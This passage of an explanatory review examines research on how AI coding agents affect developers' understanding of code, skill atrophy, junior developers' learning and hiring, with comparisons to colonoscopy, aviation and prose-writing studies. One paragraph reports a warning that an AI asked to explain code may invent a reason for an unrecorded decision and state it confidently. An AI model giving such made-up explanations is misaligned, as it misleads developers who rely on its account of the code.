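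This keeps the program running without anyone understanding it. In a follow-up survey of 80 people who build such agents, 53.9% rated the approach effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices surveyed. Their lukewarm rating carries some weight because people who make these tools might be expected to trust them. However, the survey measured their opinions, not how often the repairs succeed.

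### Do developers need to understand the code?

Sceptics reply that developers never understood all their code, since they have always used libraries they couldn't explain and copied answers from Stack Overflow. Storey accepts this, and cites 1988 research which found that no single developer understood the whole of a large system. She thinks AI lets the gap in understanding grow faster and makes it harder to notice. Another objection is that cognitive debt is just poor engineering discipline. In a second post, Storey (2026) largely agrees, but argues that even disciplined teams will struggle when producing code takes so much less effort than understanding it.

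The comparison with libraries is imperfect because a developer who doesn't understand a library can usually count on the people who wrote it to understand it. If an agent writes part of the shop and nobody reads that part closely, there may be nobody who understands it.

An interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues compared AI to a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. Programmers distrusted the first compilers and checked their output, but most eventually stopped looking at machine code. However, a compiler follows fixed rules, and developers who use one still understand their program through its source code. A request in English leaves out details, which the agent has to guess. The interviewee's solution was to keep precise specifications and tests and to regenerate the code whenever necessary. In the survey, 67.1% rated this approach effective. A team that works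 this way still has to understand what the program should do, even though it no longer has to understand each line.

Tests can replace some understanding, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. The test with 20 products would pass even if the agent had also changed the order in which the shop lists them. Passing tests is also poor evidence that a developer understands her code. In the fault-finding experiment, the handwritten and AI-assisted programs had all passed the same tests. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that people working on existing code with Copilot were faster and passed more tests, but showed no detectable gain in comprehension. With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. The result is also partly reassuring, since people got more done without a detectable loss in comprehension.

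An agent's explanations could also help, but the evidence is mixed. Six of the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment asked the agent to explain the code, and their average comprehension score was 64%, slightly below the 65% of those who pasted in the task's requirements. In the Trio experiment, people who asked for explanations did well. Both groups were tiny and chose their own approach, so neither result is conclusive. An agent also can't reliably explain a decision that nobody recorded. It can work out that the code shows one page for an empty shop, but not whether anyone wanted that. One writer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that AI may invent a reason and state it confidently.

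The evidence indicates that people understand code less well when they produce it with AI, although experiments have found only modest practical drawbacks. Those experiments lasted an hour or two and used small programs and weaker models than those of late 2026. Better agents leave fewer faults for people to repair, which strengthens the sceptics' case. But as with the automation Bainbridge described, the remaining faults may be the hardest, and a developer who has to deal with one will need the understanding she never gained. Researchers would have to follow teams for months to learn how often that happens.

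### What might help

The texts that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed contain a lot of advice on understanding AI-generated code. Some writers refuse to submit code they can't explain, or never generate more than they can review in one sitting. One has set up an agent that quizzes the developer about a change and blocks the change until she can explain it. Others write down the reasons for each decision, write the outline of the code themselves and let AI fill it in, or check every few months whether two engineers can explain each frequently changed file. Tavantzis and colleagues didn't test whether any of these practices work.

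Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, built and tested a diagram that sits beside the chat with a coding agent. It shows up to eight main parts of the program, labelled by what they do, with arrows showing how they work together. Parts blink while the agent works on them and stay highlighted after it has changed them.

Sixteen developers, half of them with a diagram, used a coding agent for three tasks that built on one another, then answered questions about the features it had built, with the code still open. The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without. Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 for no difference, was 0.03, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.53, so the diagram may have helped a lot, harmed a lot or done nothing. Both scores are low, though every participant had passed every test on all three tasks.

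Two other results were more encouraging. Developers with the diagram earned more of their points on how parts of the program relate (37 of the group's 44 points, compared with 27 of 44) and fewer on exactly where to find a piece of code. That could be a good trade, since a search can find a location in seconds. Developers with the diagram also kept up their pace, while those without it took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first. Chou and colleagues had not planned to compare pace and looked at many measures, so the pace result needs to be replicated. Even with the diagram, all eight developers admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

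A simpler remedy may be to tell people they will need the knowledge. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues on *cognitive offloading*, or letting a tool do thinking one would otherwise do oneself. People who offloaded did better on the immediate task but worse on a surprise memory test. When the researchers made participants offload but warned them about the test, the loss almost vanished. Those experiments did not involve code. If programming works the same way, requiring developers to be able to explain each change could improve their understanding even if colleagues rarely ask, because developers would read the code expecting the question.

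## Whether experienced developers lose skills they already had

The Trio experiment was about learning something new, but experienced developers also worry about losing skills they took years to build. Suppose a developer could once track down bugs like one that lets two customers buy the last item in stock, but has handed all of them to an AI agent for the past two years. To show that her skill has atrophied, someone would have to give her a similar bug to fix without AI and find that she does worse than before.

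No published study appears to have tested professional developers this way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, describes the software evidence as limited to self-reports and industry telemetry (data collected automatically from code), with "causal evidence pending". Telemetry can show that code has changed, but it doesn't measure what developers can do without AI.

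### What a proper test would need

People's abilities also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new job or a long break. A researcher would therefore need a comparison group:

$$\text{loss due to AI} = (\text{before} - \text{after})_{\text{AI users}} - (\text{before} - \text{after})_{\text{others}}$$

As an invented example, suppose developers who delegate their debugging to AI for a year fall from 80 points to 70 on an unaided test, while similar developers who debug by hand fall from 80 to 77. The loss due to delegation is 10 − 3 = 7 points. This estimate is sound only if researchers assign developers to the two groups at random, because people who feel their skills slipping may choose to delegate more.

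Such a study would be hard to run now. METR struggled to find developers willing to do even half of their tasks without AI, and this study would require some participants to go without it for months. Many would already be out of practice at coding without AI by the first test.

Some papers nevertheless treat atrophy in developers as already observed. *Agents That Teach* (2026) refers to emerging evidence that developers' core skills are eroding, but part of that evidence is the Trio experiment, in which the developers had never used the library and so had no skill in it to lose. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, writes that novices who use AI show "measurable skill atrophy", but novices in general have little skill to lose yet.

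### What developers report

There seem to be no good survey figures on how many developers think they have lost skills. Losing skills was a common worry at SAP, but this was a concern about the future, not a report that skills had already declined. Some of the posts that Baltes and colleagues collected do claim that skills have declined, but the example they quote is about other people, who "let their brains rot away", rather than the poster.

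Anthropic's 2025 interviews are more informative, though they again give no counts. One engineer said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but thought the skills could come back and said they no longer needed them. Another said they had lost only less important abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third wasn't worried, because using AI still made them think problems through and helped them learn new approaches.

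Some of the complaints are about learning less rather than losing existing skills. One person used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details instantly when talking to teammates. Now they ask AI how to use new tools and "lack the expertise". They are learning less about new tools but apparently haven't forgotten the old ones.

It may also have been too early to notice much. A year before the survey, the staff used Claude in only 28% of their work by their own estimate, so most had gone without regular practice for months rather than years. People may also misjudge changes in their own skills. A developer who never debugs alone has no chance to find out that she has become slower at it. Farrag repeats a warning from earlier research that AI assistants may weaken skills without their users noticing. A developer who forgets a command may make the opposite mistake and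 blame AI for ordinary forgetting.

Some engineers sometimes work without Claude to stay in practice, which at least gives them a chance to notice if their skills have declined. Nobody has tested how much of this practice a developer needs, or whether solving a few easy problems maintains the ability to solve hard ones.

### The paradox of supervision

Relying on AI may weaken the coding skills that developers need to check its work. Anthropic calls this problem the *paradox of supervision*, and it makes atrophy more serious. One engineer worried less about being unable to do tasks alone than about no longer being able to "safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow* similarly compares developers who supervise AI to managers, whose own technical ability limits how well they can manage.

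The stock bug shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent fixes it by making the shop check the stock just before it takes a payment. The fix looks sensible and works when the developer tries it. But if two customers pay at the same moment, the shop can check the stock for both before it records either sale, and sell the item twice. A developer who has fixed several bugs of this type will probably think of that, but one who hasn't fixed any for years may only test a single purchase.

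The argument assumes that skill helps people catch an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises an experiment that supports this. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were correct only 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the least experienced. However, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's health was at stake.

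The argument also holds only if supervising an AI fails to maintain the necessary skills, which is less certain. Developers who read every change closely get plenty of practice at reading code. They get less practice at finding the cause of a fault from scratch, but they may not need that skill to judge a proposed fix. The paradox should therefore affect careful reviewers less than developers who approve changes without reading them and so lose practice at both writing and checking code.

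### Doctors tested without their AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills by using AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor who examines the inside of the body with a camera) looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that detects these growths during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did *without* AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

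They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Once the centres had the AI, chance decided which examinations used it, according to The Hospitalist. This rules out one explanation, that the endoscopists used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas and were left with fewer to find in the others. But chance did not decide which patients came before and which came after. Margondai and colleagues list objections that other researchers have published:

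- The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find.
- Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the endoscopists spent looking.
- The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the endoscopists had lost skill.

Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. He also co-authored a Norwegian trial that did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through about 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

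| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | – | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later, without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after giving up AI than before using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these results differ from the Polish ones because of when the tests took place. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. If this explanation is right, the loss may fade once people stop using AI.

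Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never depended on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some endoscopists in the trial found its sound signal disturbing. If the experienced group largely ignored the AI, they had little reason to get worse without it. The results are also compatible with a moderate loss of skill. A rough conversion of the trial's confidence interval puts the experienced group's later rate between 23% and 31%.

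It is uncertain how far this applies to programming. An endoscopist who uses AI still does the whole examination, so she keeps practising everything except spotting growths without a prompt. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that their endoscopists became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without AI. That would be a loss of attention, not ability. The closest equivalent for a developer is reviewing code that an AI reviewer normally checks too. She may still know what a particular kind of bug looks like but have stopped looking for it.

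A developer who delegates whole tasks gives up far more practice than the endoscopists did, so she could lose more skill. But the loss might do less harm, because she can usually run the program again, look something up or ask a colleague. An endoscopist who misses a growth may not examine the patient again for years.

### Pilots and the picture in their heads

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014), pilots flew with more and more of the automation switched off. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

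With everything off, the pilots had to remember where they were, where they were going and where they should be going, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work." How well they did this was related to how often their minds had wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep such skills if they actively supervise the automation.

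The researchers did not have earlier scores for the same pilots, so the results don't show how much anyone had lost. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. The finding that manual skills hold up is also in dispute. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand and concluded that automation does erode fine-motor skills.

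Programming involves hardly any motor skill beyond typing, so Casner's less reassuring results, on cognitive skills, are the relevant ones. Finding a bug in a large program is a lot like navigating without a map, because the developer has to work out what the program is doing, predict what it will do next and notice when the prediction is wrong. An Anthropic engineer described debugging by hand as "building a model of how the system works".

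Pilots seem to lose this ability, and whether developers would too probably depends on how closely they follow what the tool does. A developer who leaves an agent to work alone is more like a pilot whose mind wanders, though she is still likely to be thinking about software. Developers also have more varied work than pilots, so they may practise the same kind of reasoning in design meetings or when they direct an agent.

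### Do the old skills still matter?

Even if developers are losing skills, they may not need them. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand and wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. Higher-level languages took over that work, and most programmers stopped learning it. One of Anthropic's engineers was "very glad" to have learned how to build linked lists, a basic way of arranging data that modern languages provide ready-made, but would rather focus on what the code makes possible. Another rejected the idea of getting "rusty" because it only makes sense if coding will one day go back to how it was before AI.

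The history supports them up to a point. Few people would now call a web developer unskilled because she can't write assembly language. But one engineer pointed out that the change had a downside, since most engineers no longer understand in depth how programs handle memory. And programmers could do without the older skills because they rarely had to check what the compiler produced. The comparison holds for the developer with the stock bug only if she no longer has to check the agent's code. Anthropic's staff still had to check code from Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, the models they were using in August 2025. It becomes more plausible that developers can skip this check as agents improve, and some already do for code that does little harm if it fails.

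The engineer who expected lost skills to come back also has a reasonable argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer needs her debugging skills once in five years and could recover them in two weeks. Practising one afternoon a month would take 60 afternoons, or about 30 working days, to avoid ten days of relearning, so she should let the skill fade. But if she needs it because the shop is down and customers can't pay, she won't have two weeks. Nobody has measured how long developers take to recover lost skills, and the Norwegian trial is only weak evidence that they would recover them quickly.

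Evidence on older tools is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that students who used calculators got better at mathematics. Those students were still learning, so the reviews are more about learning skills than losing them. Calculator users also still decide what to calculate, while an agent can take over much of that thinking.

One of Anthropic's engineers compared Claude to satellite navigation, which may be a closer parallel. Margondai and colleagues report that people who habitually used GPS had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. That result comes from a study that followed the same people over time, as a test of atrophy should, but did not randomly assign anyone to use GPS, and people who are losing their sense of direction have good reason to use it more.

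### Wider reach: new skill or borrowed ability?

Anthropic's staff also reported doing work they used to avoid. Several described becoming more "full-stack", or able to work on every part of an application, from the user interface to the database. One said they could now work "very capably" in areas they had been scared to touch. Any skills developers gain in new areas might make up for those they lose in their own specialties.

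But another engineer's experience suggests that some of this ability is the tool's. The engineer, who normally worked on the parts of programs that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude. When the surprised designers asked about it, the engineer replied, "Claude did this - I just prompted it."

An experiment at Boston Consulting Group tested whether people who can do new work with AI can also do it alone. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned some consultants to receive ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and training in using it. The others learned to use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow. In early 2024, 487 consultants each completed two of three data science tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each. More than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics.

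The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the others on the coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. In coding, they came within 14 points of the average for the firm's data scientists, who worked without AI. Then everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as how to select rows of data in Python. Those who had used it earlier did no better than those who hadn't.

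Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes a person stronger only while it is worn. The comparison fits the results, with some reservations. Five short questions are a much narrower test than a 90-minute task, and the consultants did not repeat any of the tasks without help. They also can't have relied on ChatGPT for everything, because the researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT alone would get them wrong. The control group spent just as long practising with other sources, so both groups may have learned a little.

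The experiment lasted a few hours, whereas Anthropic's engineers could already program and had months to learn from working in new areas. Some of them have probably gained real skill. One engineer said Claude had changed both how fast they could learn and how fast they could "be effective without fully learning things", which suggests that engineers have trouble telling which of the two has happened to them. One test would be to ask the engineer who built the interface to make a smaller one without Claude.

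Abilities that developers have only with AI's help are still valuable. The interface got built, and it impressed the designers. But these abilities don't replace lost skill when a developer has to judge the AI's work. Wiles and colleagues also found a warning sign here when they asked participants, after the tasks, how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven problems. For the four it could not solve, the consultants who had just used it rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other participants did.

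## Junior developers, mentoring and the route to senior work

Experienced developers can check an AI's work with skills they gained before they used AI. A senior engineer at Anthropic mostly used Claude where they already knew what a good answer should look like, which they had learned by programming "the hard way". They thought that earlier in their career they would have needed "a lot of deliberate effort" to keep improving instead of accepting whatever the model produced. Junior developers still have to acquire that judgment, and AI tools are changing most of the ways they used to learn it.

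### How juniors have usually become seniors

A new developer at the online shop might start by fixing the empty last page, because little would go wrong if she took two days over it. She reads code she has never seen and picks up how the shop stores its products as she works, an example of incidental learning. She asks a colleague why an empty shop should still show one page. A senior developer reviews her change and suggests a clearer name for a variable, and her next task is a little harder.

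Researchers who study apprenticeship use the term *legitimate peripheral participation* for the way newcomers join a working group, start with low-stakes tasks and gradually move to more central ones. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) applies the idea to software. One senior developer interviewed for the paper began as a part-time developer, writing code as told and spending his days debugging and testing. Another did minor jobs carefully and studied tutorials on his own until colleagues trusted him with more. Neither followed a formal training plan, so this route to senior work could disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

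### Small tasks

In March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed 14 people in South Korea whom they found through their own networks. Six were seniors with at least six years in the industry. The eight "juniors" were students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers, so the findings about junior work inside companies come from the seniors.

These seniors said they now used AI for much of the routine work they would once have given to juniors. Yu and Moon call this *absorption*. A start-up founder had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and saw "no impact whatsoever". He could think of nothing a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won. Yet he was also the senior who had learned his trade through debugging and testing. His company saves money now, but a shortage of seniors would take years to appear and might hurt a different company.

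A senior at a large enterprise disagreed. He too could now do most of what juniors used to do, but he said the juniors' own work and learning had hardly changed. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes at large companies protect junior tasks, but this is only a guess based mainly on the contrast between two people.

Juniors who keep their jobs can also miss out on easy tasks. One Anthropic engineer worried about not learning on an easy case first and then struggling with a harder one. But another said the tools made juniors "more bold" in choosing projects. Juniors who attempt harder work sooner may learn more from it, provided they do enough of the thinking themselves.

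### Over-reliance and avoidance

In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied juniors who already had jobs. In the summer of 2025 they recruited ten engineers with at most a year of full-time experience and ten seniors with at least five years. Five seniors helped choose a realistic debugging task. The juniors then had 30 minutes to repair an unfamiliar web application with three bugs and no error messages, using Cursor's agent. The other five seniors reviewed the juniors' code and prompts.

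Five juniors fixed all three bugs and three fixed two. The two least successful knew little about React, the JavaScript library behind the application, but used the agent in opposite ways. One relied on it heavily, fixed one bug and compared coding with agents to "free-falling". The other mostly asked it about concepts, fixed none and thought afterwards that they should have used it more. Of the three who fixed all the bugs fastest, one already knew React and another had used Cursor with React before. Prior knowledge may therefore have mattered as much as how the juniors used the agent.

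In their everyday work, too, the juniors tended either to rely heavily on AI or to avoid it when the code was unfamiliar. One trusted Cursor more than themselves, and another noticed how dependent they had become on Copilot when it stopped working for a while. A third avoided agents because a quick answer now "might not be faster next time". On familiar code, most juniors used AI only for small changes that they could check.

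After the task, the juniors' average confidence in their ability to code without AI had fallen from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5. Feng and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without AI, so the drop may have come from spending half an hour on a confusing program. The interviews are more informative about how the juniors felt. Several described feeling like impostors, and one said of AI-written code, "It has my name on it, but I have no idea why it works." Two still felt a sense of accomplishment when they had helped design the solution.

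Employers limited these choices. Sixteen of the 20 participants said their company actively encouraged AI use, and three had to use particular tools regularly. Others, in tightly regulated businesses, could use only approved tools or older models. Feng and colleagues conclude that company policy constrains developers more than their own preferences do. The interviews show that policy sets limits, but they did not measure how much of developers' behaviour it explains. Ten juniors with the same tool and task also behaved very differently. Deadlines matter too, as four juniors said they would not have used AI for the task if they had had much more time.

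Yu and Moon found similar pressure at universities. One student had wanted to do his assignments himself, but his classmates were getting nearly perfect scores with ChatGPT, so he started using it too. He earned the same grade in two related courses and felt he had learned much more in the one where AI couldn't do the assignments. This is one student's impression of two different courses, though Yu and Moon call the conditions nearly controlled.

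### Questions and mentoring

Many of Anthropic's staff now take their questions to Claude first. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. A senior engineer found it "sad" that juniors came with questions less often, but thought that they got better answers and learned faster. The claim about better answers and faster learning is less certain than the claim that juniors ask less often, because a senior who hears fewer questions has fewer chances to find out what juniors understand.

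It is plausible, though, because without AI, juniors would often have had no help. One of the juniors interviewed by Feng and colleagues said that the seniors on their team were usually too busy to review code thoroughly. Another junior's mentor had told them to take any further questions to ChatGPT. An assistant's answers are weakest on the history of a program. One junior took "why" questions to people, since a colleague might be the only source for the reason behind a decision. A colleague may also notice that a junior is solving the wrong problem, whereas several seniors warned that AI can confidently lead the junior to a solution to that wrong problem.

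Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports a February 2026 survey of almost 900 people about learning. It found that 64% of developers used AI to learn, up from 44% in 2025 and 37% in 2024. Among early-career developers, 36% turned to AI first to learn something. Experienced developers were about equally likely to start with AI (29%) or technical documentation (30%).

Only 1% used AI alone, and 58% used both AI and documentation. Stack Overflow interprets the combination as people checking what AI tells them. But the figures appear to cover resources used over the past three years, so someone who switched entirely to AI a year ago would still count as using both. The earlier percentages come from the much larger annual surveys, so the exact growth is uncertain. Stack Overflow has an interest in showing that developers still need human answers, and OpenAI, which helped design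 the survey, has one in showing that AI is useful. The 64% and 1% figures also don't measure how much anyone learned.

### Code review

AI can also reduce what juniors learn from reviews. At the company described earlier that set out to double its output, reviewers came to comment on a much smaller share of pull requests. The researchers did not study learning, but juniors get no written feedback to learn from when reviewers don't comment. One senior developer told Feng and colleagues that AI can produce so much code that reviewers become exhausted and let through changes they haven't fully understood.

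A good review can still teach juniors when an agent wrote the code. Another senior developer asks juniors why they chose an approach and what they expect to happen next. A junior who answers that the agent chose it at least learns what she needs to study. But asking these questions takes more of the senior's time than correcting the code. A third senior complained that juniors now often report a fault without suggesting a cause.

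### Where juniors and seniors disagree

The junior developers Yu and Moon studied felt they were losing the chance to make knowledge their own, but most of the seniors considered the situation manageable. One senior thought a junior could easily make up for missing domain knowledge with AI, yet when hiring he most valued people who had worked directly with real data. Another expected people who had built things with AI since childhood to arrive "at a senior level", but called today's juniors "in-between".

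Yu and Moon attribute the difference to position. Seniors already have the experience they need to judge AI's output, so they don't notice how hard that experience has become to get. The quotations also suggest a less innocent explanation, that the start-up founder saw the problem but had little reason to pay for solving it. He said that his generation was fine because of its experience but the next one wouldn't be, asked who would become the next senior, and said nobody had a solution.

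Students and seniors both saw knowing what not to do as the missing skill. A student said, "I don't know what not to do," and a senior defined seniority as knowing how work should not be done. The seniors in the study by Feng and colleagues also valued mistakes as a way to learn, but they disagreed about how AI affects that learning. One thought AI could help juniors "create messes faster" and learn from them. Another feared that juniors were losing the habit of thinking problems through. One also said that juniors who had started their careers with AI might steer it better than some seniors.

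### Fewer first jobs

Developers can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track employment using records from ADP, an American payroll company. In January 2026, using data up to September 2025, they reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its peak in late 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated in July 2026, still shows a large decline in that group, modest declines among somewhat older developers and growth among the rest.

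The August 2026 revision of the study gives a similar figure, 19%, for something else. It covers 22- to 25-year-olds in *all* the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service. Their employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The first group is therefore short of the second by

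$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave them. So juniors who already have a job mostly keep their chance to learn, but fewer people get that chance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline. They tested several rival explanations by comparing young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

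| Adjusted for | Remaining gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work (two measures) | 15.2 and 17.3 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work and education together | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, and the 8-point gap that remains after all three adjustments could be due to chance. But adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic but had lost that advantage by November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They then kept falling relative to other occupations for more than three years, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

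Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the gap hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations. But that test excludes software developers, so it can't show why their numbers fell.

Other research is divided, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged AI use. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. The cause affects whether the jobs will return, but either way fewer young developers are getting this practice.

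### Attempts to restore the learning

*Teaching agents.* SHIELD, a prototype from the consulting company Accenture presented in *Agents That Teach*, works alongside Claude Code. Suppose a shop's program keeps contacting a payment service that is down, and the coding agent changes it to wait longer after each failure. SHIELD reads the agent's stated reasons and checks them against a record of what the developer seems to know. If the idea looks new to her, SHIELD queues a question about it, which she can answer when she likes. If her answer reveals a gap, she gets a short lesson and later a second question. The designers reported encouraging reactions to demonstrations but had not yet tested whether developers learn from it.

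*Reviewing prompts as well as code.* Feng and colleagues suggest that a junior submit two or three important prompts with each change, and a short explanation in her own words. The five seniors in their study tried something similar, spending 12 minutes on each junior's work. They spotted aimless prompting and changes that the junior had not examined closely, and they could suggest better approaches. This shows that prompts can inform a reviewer, but not that juniors improve as a result. The seniors also had doubts. One compared reviewing prompts to questioning someone's use of Stack Overflow, and two preferred to pair with the junior when they could.

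A senior interviewed by Yu and Moon described how her team introduces newcomers through "first step, one step, big step". The first step can be as small as adding a missing full stop, but the newcomer takes it through review and into the live product. Later, the newcomer has to find and solve a problem without instructions. The team deliberately keeps these small tasks for newcomers, even though an agent could do them in seconds. The evidence for this approach is one team's own account.

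Yu and Moon point to aviation and nuclear power as models for unaided practice. The American aviation regulator urges airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, and nuclear operators must train regularly in simulators. The Anthropic engineers who sometimes work without Claude do so out of personal habit, but a junior with a deadline may need her manager to set aside the time. Pilots and nuclear operators are also keeping up a skill they already have, whereas a junior who is still learning would probably need more practice, and more help when she gets stuck.

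*Tools that make the learner do some of the work.* This approach has the best experimental support of the five. The evidence comes from the short trials of structured prompts and a programming workbench described earlier, which tested students and other learners. To find out whether the same methods help juniors become seniors, an employer would have to randomly assign some new hires to use them and, a year or two later, compare how well each group handles an unfamiliar fault without AI.

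## What experiments on writing prose show about skill and enjoyment

Nobody has yet run that kind of long trial with new developers, but experiments on writing prose can partly substitute for one. People learn to write, as they learn to program, by practice, and an AI can produce a finished draft of either prose or code from a short request. Researchers can recruit thousands of people who already know how to write a letter, have them write one with AI, ask whether they enjoyed it, and then have them write another without help. Few programming studies have done all of this. However, most participants in the prose experiments were students or people recruited online, so the results provide little evidence about novelists, journalists or translators who regard writing as their craft.

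### Faster, better and more enjoyable

Noy and Zhang describe the best-known experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, they gave 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two short writing tasks from their own fields, such as a press release or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second task.

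Participants with ChatGPT took an average of 17 minutes on that task, compared with 27 for the others. Experienced people in the same occupations, who didn't know which texts involved ChatGPT, rated the ChatGPT group's work about 4.5 out of 7 and the other group's 3.8. The ChatGPT group also enjoyed the task more, by about half a standard deviation. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average person with ChatGPT enjoyed the task more than roughly two thirds of the people without it. Noy and Zhang label this "job satisfaction" in their chart, but participants rated only this task.

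Very little of this enjoyment can have come from writing sentences. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first answer unchanged. About half said they edited it, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in, and longer editing did not bring higher grades. They may have been pleased to finish early or to avoid a chore. The novelty may also have helped, since 68% had never used ChatGPT. The experiment also raised participants' excitement and worry about AI, but both effects had disappeared two weeks later.

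The better grades measure performance with ChatGPT's help rather than skill, because Noy and Zhang did not ask anyone to write without it afterwards. Two months later, 42% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the previous week, compared with 27% of the others.

### When people only approve the text

A press release is a chore for many people, but a short story is more personal. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT on the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of dividing the work:

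| Design | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | ChatGPT, with the student's approval | ChatGPT, with the student's approval |
| Human Creativity | The student | ChatGPT, with the student's approval |
| Copilot | Both together | Both together |

The three groups took about the same time, but the students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied than the others. Their rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, on a seven-point scale, while the other groups' ratings showed no comparable fall. These students later expressed less pride in their stories and a weaker sense of partnership with the AI. One felt "super removed from the content of the story".

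This evidence is only suggestive. Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each group's ratings changed between the two days, and chance could explain the differences between the groups. The rules were also stricter than in most real work, because students in the first group could not contribute any ideas. Even a developer who delegates a whole feature to an agent can object to its plan.

The second group is the most relevant to programming because these students planned their stories and left the drafting to ChatGPT, as a developer might design a feature and let an agent implement it. They were more satisfied than the students who only approved. Orchard similarly found that he still enjoyed puzzles after he moved from writing code to designing programs. The Danish engineers also directed their tools, but they felt a loss. The students were writing for course credit and had not built careers on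 drafting, so they may have missed it less.

### Ownership, memory and brain recordings

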